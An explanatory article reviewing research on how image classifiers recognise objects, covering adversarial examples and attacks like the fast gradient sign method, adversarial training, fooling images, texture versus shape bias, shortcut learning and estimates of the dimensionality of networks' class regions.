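# Texture bias, adversarial examples and whether vision networks have the right concepts

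## How image classifiers can see what people do not

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "African crocodile". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on ordinary photographs but also make errors that no person would make. Since 2013, researchers have studied those errors as evidence of how the networks recognise things.

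In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas by no more than 1% of the brightness range at any point. People still see bananas in the altered copy, but ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified it as an African crocodile. Other alterations within the same limit produced the labels "baseball" and "power drill".

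Such a network may have the concept of a banana, or it may have only learned something that correlates with the label "banana" in most photographs. Here, a concept is what an output class or some part of the network's internal activity stands for, judged by which images it responds to and how the network uses it. By that standard, ResNet-50's "banana" class has a problem, because the network does not label as a banana an image that any person would. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the network's concept or in using human vision as the measure.

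### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for full brightness, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the literature gives changes to an image as fractions like 4/255, meaning four brightness steps.

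The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so a network with a thousand classes divides 100% among them even for a picture that shows no particular object. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct labels of example images more probable, without anyone specifying what a banana or any other class looks like.

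Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image. It applies the same grid at every position, so an edge gets the same response wherever it lies, and each layer combines only neighbouring values. A vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. It then uses self-attention to update each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer on. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the transformer has to learn from data the spatial relations that a convolutional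 network has built in.

Both kinds of network compute many intermediate quantities between the pixels and the final scores. A feature is one of these quantities, usually the activity of a single neuron (one unit in a layer) or of a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found a neuron in a handwritten-digit network that responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke. But when they picked a direction at random, the images that activated it most strongly had just as much in common. They concluded that the information lies more in the layer's activity as a whole than in individual neurons, which makes it harder to know where in a network to look for a concept.

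Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check the labels. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images. Researchers mostly use the subset from a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images, each with one label.

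In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won that competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. One well-practised person managed 5.1%, and by early 2015 a network had reached 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which announced that result, warned that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Many of the person's errors came from confusing similar categories or not knowing that a category was on the list. These errors reflect unfamiliarity with ImageNet's categories rather than poor eyesight, so a network can avoid them without having a better concept of a dog than a person has.

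### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong, usually by a change people do not notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write this as two conditions. Let x be an image with the correct label c\*, and let δ be the change. Then

- the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c\*, and
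- the size of δ is at most ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers usually measure a perturbation's size by the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to four brightness steps. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that without a budget the definition would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile. The budget is a rough stand-in for "people do not notice", and it appeals to researchers largely because it is easy to compute.

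Szegedy and colleagues reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks in December 2013. They used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on every image they tried. In their best-known figure, AlexNet classifies every one of a varied set of altered photographs as "ostrich". The average change across 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps.

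Two further findings made this hard to dismiss as a glitch. First, a network still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them barely legible, but deliberate changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Second, digits altered to fool one network also caused a second, smaller network to misclassify 20.3% of them, though larger random noise caused it no errors. The two networks therefore shared at least some of the weakness that the attack exploits.

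A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples arise because small changes across very many input dimensions add up to a large change in the network's output.

Consider a classifier with two classes, "banana" and "crocodile", and a single layer. It multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds everything up to a score s. The probability of "banana" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose that a photograph scores s = 1, which gives "banana" 73%. The attacker may move each input by 4/255, or about 0.0157, and moves each one in whichever direction lowers the score: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, the score falls by

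150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36.

The new score is −1.36, and the probability of "banana" drops to 20%. Each input lowered the score by about 0.000016 on average. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, a typical random shift is √150,528 ≈ 388 times smaller, about 0.006, and the probability of "banana" stays at 73%.

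In general the score moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs, so the same ε moves the score further on larger images. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a one-layer classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that the layers behave nearly linearly much of the time, because that makes the networks easier to train, and that this is enough for the attack to work.

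The paper also concluded that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". The arithmetic alone does not establish this. It explains how a large number of tiny weights can add up to a wrong answer, but not whether those weights track something real in photographs of bananas or accidents of the training set.

### Attacks and defences

To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, because they cannot simply read the harmful direction off the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's error would rise or fall with a small increase in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. For a linear classifier this is exactly the most harmful change the budget allows, and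 for any other model it is an approximation.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a repeated version, projected gradient descent. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again, moving the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. They restarted the attack from many random points around the same image and reached nearly the same level of error each time. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

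Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. The true figure may be lower, since a stronger attack could still be found. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, but 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes.

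The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights: the average, over training images, of the largest error that any allowed change can cause.

The training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their original labels before attacking the next batch. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The best figure in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) is 75.28%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a large transformer, Swin-L, at 79.7% on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.3% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

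Bunzel compared 30 ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial examples with ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. This may be because adversarial training removes something that was helping the network classify images correctly.

### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

Adversarial examples are made by altering a picture of something. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (December 2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead generated images that depicted nothing recognizable but that AlexNet classified with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which made random changes to a population of images and kept a changed image whenever AlexNet assigned it a higher probability for a class than it had given any earlier image.

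When the program mutated pixels one by one, the results looked like television static. This mostly failed on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. A second version built images from regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, and its median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People could not have named these images either, but the labels make some sense once you know them. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

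Nguyen and colleagues attribute AlexNet's confidence in these images to its training, which rewards the use of any feature that separates one category from the other 999. Red stitching may be enough to identify a baseball, even in an image with no ball. When they deleted some of the repeated elements from their images, the confidence dropped a little in many cases. The extra copies had therefore raised AlexNet's confidence, even where no real object has so many, which suggests that it was responding to parts mostly regardless of how they fit together.

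Fooling images are weaker evidence against a network's concepts than they may seem, because softmax makes the network choose among its classes and ordinary training never shows it a non-object. They can still be made, however. Salvatore and colleagues made them for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". They started from random noise and followed the gradient to produce images that score at least 0.6 against "a photo of a bedroom" but still look like noise.

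### Texture and shape

The red stitching on the false baseball is a cue, a property of the image that can help identify what is in it. Much of the debate is about which cues networks use. Texture is a repeating surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, like the wrinkles of an elephant's skin. Local shape is the form of an object's parts, such as the trunk or an ear. Global shape is the arrangement of those parts into a whole elephant.

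Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use simple operations to separate global shape, parts and texture. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the global shape but leaves many parts intact. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too but leaves texture in every piece. To remove texture, they apply a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves edges. The separation is never perfect because fine texture is made of small edges, and where one divides texture from shape affects an experiment's results.

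### Putting the same images to people and networks

Showing that people and networks differ requires testing both on the same images. The comparison is awkward because few people know ImageNet's thousand categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) groups ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and requires every participant to choose one of them for every image. Many later experiments follow this design.

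In each trial of the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, a small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise for another 200. The participant then picks a category from a grid of 16 names or presses a button marked "not clear". For the network, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category.

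The experiments show people each image briefly, followed by noise, to limit feedback in the brain. Standard classifiers pass information forward through their layers once, whereas the brain also sends signals from later stages back to earlier ones. With less feedback, people have to answer from something closer to a single forward pass. The experiments therefore measure human vision at a glance, and people with more time might do better.

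People disagree with each other too, so a network shouldn't be expected to agree with them 100% of the time. Reznik and colleagues showed each of their images to ten people, who chose between two labels, and then predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. These predictions were right 85–87% of the time. That rate is the ceiling for a network, because one that matched individual people that often would be about as good a guide to a person's answer as other people's answers are.

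Accuracy complicates the comparison further. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images, and whose errors have nothing to do with each other, will still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out. Researchers therefore use a corrected measure, error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

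Error consistency is 0 when two observers share errors no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they err on exactly the same images. When *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested networks on distorted photographs, the best were at least as accurate as people, but their error consistency with people was only about half that between people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) later recalculated those results and found margins of error so wide that no network was clearly different from its neighbours in the ranking. The large gap between networks and people is therefore better supported than the ranking of the networks. On one test in *More Accurate, Less Human*, however, the strongest recent models agreed with people more closely than the average pair of people agreed with each other.

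Researchers draw four conclusions from these findings. Some hold that networks recognise objects by the wrong cues, mainly texture, where people would use shape. Others argue that networks use real patterns that people cannot see but that predict the labels of new photographs. A third view, from studies of networks' internal activity, is that the concepts are sound but interfere with one another because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Critics of the experiments reply that the comparison with people is unfair because people and networks face different tasks under different conditions, which alone may explain their different answers.

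## The view that networks recognise objects by the wrong cues

A test score counts the labels a network gets right but doesn't show how the network chose them. Suppose that nearly every photograph of a cow in a collection also shows grass. A network that detects grass will then score almost as well as one that detects cows, both on the training photographs and on new ones from the same collection. Training rewards any cue that makes the correct label more probable, so it does little to favour detecting cows over detecting grass. Researchers who think networks use the wrong cues believe that ImageNet contains many cues like the grass. They think networks score highly despite having concepts unlike ours, and that the difference shows only when someone breaks the link between the cue and the label.

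### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of this kind a shortcut, meaning one that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. As a demonstration, they trained a small network on pictures of a single star or moon. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than guessing when the researchers broke it, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like.

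Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set, not more pictures from the same source, can show whether a network uses shape, position or pixel count. Stars and moons of random sizes, for example, would defeat a network that counts pixels. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image and so could not have used position in this way.

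Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

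Animals can also rely on the wrong cues. Rats in one maze seemed to tell colours apart remarkably well for a species with crude colour vision, until the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. Their high scores therefore did not show that they had learned red and green.

What makes a cue wrong is less obvious. The metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, and grass is not part of a cow. But wrinkled grey skin is a property of elephants, and a network that relies on it has learned part of what an elephant is. Critics object that it treats this one attribute as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine we may want a machine to improve on human judgement instead of copying it.

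### Recognition from small patches

A network can take a very large shortcut on ImageNet by classifying images from small local features alone. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 so that each final feature depends on one small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Their network, BagNet, scores every square separately for every class and then averages the scores. Because it ignores where the squares are relative to one another, a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence of a bicycle than a picture of a bicycle would.

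With squares 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the image, BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. With squares 33 pixels wide, it reached 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93%.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares had determined each answer. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and so confused them with printed T-shirts. It labelled a picture of a cleaver as a "granny smith" apple because of the green edges of some sliced cucumber.

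BagNet shows that local patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet. To test whether ordinary networks also rely on them, Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network from 2014, images that a program had scrambled to keep the local patterns but destroy their arrangement. People found many of these images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The researchers also blanked out several patches at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of blanking out each alone. The two are equal by design in BagNet, and they were nearly equal in VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, so how VGG-16 used one part of an image hardly depended on distant parts.

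Deeper and more accurate networks resembled BagNet less, and distant patches interacted more in them. The scrambling program also does not work with ResNets, so the most striking of these results concerns one older design.

### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They first removed texture by reducing photographs to black silhouettes or thin edges, and people recognised far more of these images than networks did. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes or edge drawings, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

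They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. The program adjusts the pixels until the image produces activity in a trained network's deeper layers like that of the first picture, which preserves the layout. At the same time, it matches the overall statistics of the network's activity to those produced by the second picture, which adds the texture. One result had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three predictions included no kind of cat.

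The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals the textures were mostly skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, because if a network can't recognise elephant skin on its own, its response to a cat with elephant skin doesn't show whether it relies on texture or shape.

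The researchers made five images for each pairing of one of 16 shape categories with one of 16 texture categories, 1,280 in total. They left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and had 1.5 seconds to choose a category. The researchers asked them which object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

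The researchers then calculated the shape bias, which is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Shape bias ignores any answer that matches neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks, so ResNet-50's 22.1% does not mean that it named the texture on the other 78% of all images. The measure shows which cue the network favours when its answer matches one of them, but not how well it uses either.

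The difference between people and networks held up in several further checks. When the researchers told a new group of ten people to ignore shape and name the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result does not come from people guessing what the experimenters wanted. Deeper, wider and more compact networks were all texture-biased, as was a network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection. The texture bias was weaker when the researchers used a cruder conflict, a silhouette filled with a texture. Critics have since questioned whether the style-transfer images separate the two cues fairly. But *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) again found networks substantially more texture-biased than people, though less so when the images included shading and shadows.

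### Retraining on Stylized-ImageNet

A preference for texture could come from the design of convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, or from the photographs they are trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur may have the brushwork of a seascape. This mostly preserves the overall shape, but texture no longer predicts the label.

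They first checked that small patches were no longer enough, by training and testing ResNet-50 and the BagNets of Brendel and Bethge on each collection. The figures are top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Width of the region each final feature sees | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no special limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
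| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting the network to 9-pixel squares lowers its accuracy by 23 percentage points on ImageNet and by 69 on Stylized-ImageNet. A network has to combine information over longer distances to do well on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 learned to do this, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%.

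So the same architecture can learn to rely on texture or shape, depending on its training images. Geirhos and colleagues ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" A simpler experiment from 2024, *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, also suggests this. Networks that relied on colour or texture when they could were able to learn shape when nothing else was available, in pictures of plain grey rectangles or of the letters L and T. This is what the shortcut account predicts. It also means that texture bias is a property of networks trained on certain photographs, and may change if they are trained on different ones.

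It is unclear whether relying on shape makes a network better overall. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas the normal version reached only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. It also did better in one set of tests with nearly every distortion, including noise and low contrast, but not with blur. However, its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 60.2%, against 76.1% for the normal version. On a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the normal network's 76.7. Training on both collections together lowered the score to 69.3. The gain in robustness thus seems to depend on training with both kinds of image, and a network that cannot rely on texture seems to lose useful information.

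### Local and global shape

A network with a high shape bias may still lack our concept of an elephant if it uses only local shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was true of AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16.

In their first experiment, they filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for 5 of the 40 and the texture for 4. The other 31 answers matched neither, which is evidence against the view that networks recognise objects by texture alone. For example, VGG-19's top three answers for an aeroplane with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order.

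The network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest this may be because objects such as sofas vary more in texture than animals such as leopards do, and because an animal's outline changes with its pose. They also suggest that manufactured objects may have more distinctive parts, which a network could use without representing the object's overall shape.

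The networks did even worse on photographs of glass figurines, and neither gave a correct first answer for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled a glass polar bear a "can opener" and a goose a "web site". The networks also gave no correct first answers in 40 attempts at simple outline drawings, which people named easily. VGG-19's most common answer to these was "envelope", probably because a thin black line on white looks more like stationery than anything else in its training set. Baker and colleagues accept that a failure on outlines does not prove that a network ignores shape in photographs.

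The last experiment was a better test. The researchers took shapes and disrupted their overall arrangement while preserving local features of the contour. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When the researchers instead altered the contour locally and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the shapes correctly. Unfamiliarity cannot easily explain both results, since the networks handled one set of altered shapes well. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had some access to local shape and none to global shape. They tested two convolutional networks, from 2012 and 2014, and later tests suggest that newer networks have some access to global shape.

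### Cues that work on internet photographs

Har-Shalom and Weiss (2025) reviewed a decade of such experiments in *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?*, published in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*. They found that networks often change their answers when someone alters a few pixels, the background or the lighting, changes that barely affect human recognition. Yet networks may keep the same answer when someone cuts an image into patches and shuffles them, which people struggle to recognise. Har-Shalom and Weiss concluded that networks have learned fairly low-level cues, which work extremely well on images from the internet but fail on many others that people classify easily.

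The two mismatches support the conclusion better together than either does alone. A network that was only fragile might have our concepts but apply them badly. If its classification also stays the same after changes that stop us from seeing the object, the network seems to be tracking something else.

Some of the evidence for fragility needs careful reading, however. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel, as if the camera had turned very slightly. They tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large models trained on huge collections of images, by finding which of 1,300 other images of the same class each model represented as most similar to the photograph. For about 40% of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed which image was most similar.

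All 1,300 candidates belonged to the same class, so a small change in the model's internal activity could be enough to swap one golf ball for another. DINOv2's label changed much less often, for about 6.5% of photographs under the worst one-pixel shift and 2.4% under a random one. Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that involves no retraining. A fixed rule, which may even be a random filter, picks which crop of the photograph to classify, so that two shifted copies usually lead to the same crop. This cut the 40% to about 5% and lowered DINOv2's accuracy by less than two percentage points. If such a crude fix works, much of the instability has little to do with whether the model has a good concept of a golf ball.

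### Counting the dimensions of a class

All these experiments test a network on images that a researcher thought of making. Salvatore and colleagues ask more broadly which of all possible images a network classifies as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%.

The set is too large to list, so they sample it. A program starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the probability of "cat" passes 90%. With up to a million such samples, they can estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members can differ.

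They use two measures. The first, the participation ratio, starts from the variance of the samples along each of a set of perpendicular directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 20 if the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others, and close to 1 if almost all the variance lies along one direction.

To calculate the second measure, the two-nearest-neighbour dimension, the researchers divide each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the samples lie on a surface with d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a given value μ with probability μ^(−d). On a line, where d = 1, the median ratio is 2. In 20 dimensions it is only 1.035, because a point's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance in high dimensions. The researchers then find the d that best fits the observed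 ratios. The method underestimates d when d is large, so the values for networks are minimums.

| Network and images | Dimensions available | Participation ratio: network / photographs | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension: network / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 / 20 | no figure |
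| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 / 20 | at least 3,450 / 45 |

On CIFAR-10, photographs of a class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions, while the images that the network assigns to that class vary along about 3,060, nearly as many as an image has. The paper's title refers to "exponential misalignment" because the number of distinct images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten distinguishable steps along each dimension, 20 dimensions allow 10²⁰ images and 3,060 allow 10³⁰⁶⁰.

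Salvatore and colleagues think this explains adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" set runs through nearly the whole space of images, then any photograph of a truck has a "cat" image close by. To make this precise they replace the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions where every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

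(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius.

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, so the term is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, and adds something only if the random image lies outside it. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all of them. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

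The formula also shows that a class must be large as well as high-dimensional to come close to every image. If R is zero, the two terms add up to D/6, or 512, whatever d is. A pea has as many dimensions as the room it lies in, but most of the room is far from the pea. The simulation builds in the size by using radii that give the full ellipsoid roughly the volume estimated for a real network's class.

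Tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of resistance to attack matched the main predictions. The more attacks a network resisted, the fewer dimensions its classes filled, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. As the number of dimensions fell, the squared distance from random noise to the class rose from almost zero to about 600. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise for all ten classes, but a person could make out a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from a network with 71%. Those three classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

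This is a correlation, and part of it is nearly true by definition, since a network can resist attacks only if other classes' images lie some distance from each photograph. The fall in dimensions is more informative, because nobody had trained these networks to produce it. The correlation doesn't show whether fewer dimensions cause the resistance or adversarial training causes both.

The researchers also gave CLIP, which matches images to text, a prompt made of random letters. The images that CLIP accepted for it filled as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". The researchers take this as a sign of how badly CLIP's concepts fit ours. But since a meaningless prompt gives the same result, the number of dimensions may mostly reflect how easily someone can push CLIP's output in any direction, rather than its concept of a bedroom. The threshold for accepting an image is also odd.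 It is about twice the score that CLIP typically gives a real photograph, so the set for "bedroom" probably leaves out most photographs of bedrooms.

### What people would accept as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues base the human side of the comparison on photographs rather than on people, treating the photographs of a class as if they represented everything a person would accept as a member of it. But people also accept line drawings, cartoons, silhouettes, photographic negatives and pictures partly obscured by static. A set including all of these would vary in many more than 10 or 20 ways.

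How many more dimensions the human set has depends on the measure. People still see a cat in a photograph of one when every pixel value is changed by an amount too small to notice. This holds whichever way each of the 3,072 values moves, so in the strict sense the human set has 3,072 dimensions too. These changes would barely affect the participation ratio, because faint noise adds very little variance compared with the differences between photographs. Heavier distortions would raise it, but Salvatore and colleagues do not estimate by how much, so their figure for people is best read as a minimum.

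The network's samples are skewed the opposite way. The search for them starts from random noise, which varies equally in every direction, and with an ordinary network it ends almost where it began, so the samples keep the spread of the noise. If the program had started from photographs of trucks and changed each one slightly until the network classified it as a cat, the samples would still look like trucks, and their participation ratio would presumably be close to that of truck photographs. The figure of 3,060 describes how the network responds to noise, and photographs are a tiny part of what it covers.

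A fairer comparison would therefore narrow the gap in dimensions, perhaps by a lot, but it would not make the network classify noise more like people do. A person shown those samples sees static and would not call it a cat, let alone with 90% confidence.

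## The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the correct label, even on new images. A network learns these patterns because they help it classify, and an attacker fools the network by altering them, though the change may look like static to a person. If they are right, the image of bananas that ResNet-50 labelled a crocodile contained something typical of crocodile photographs.

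Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that the mistake lies in our idea of which cues are natural. For a network, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a cue than any other property that predicts the label equally well.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

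E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

E[minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 in either direction on any image. In the worst case the correlation becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class.

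The paper also covers the case where the cues in each class follow bell curves. The best classifier then weights each independent cue by its average divided by its variance. For example, a strong cue might average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while a faint cue averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier using only the strong cue is right 84% of the time, while one using only the faint cue is right 98% of the time, because the faint cue varies so little within each class. The best classifier gives the strong cue a weight of 1 and the faint cue a weight of 200, and is right 98.7% of the time.

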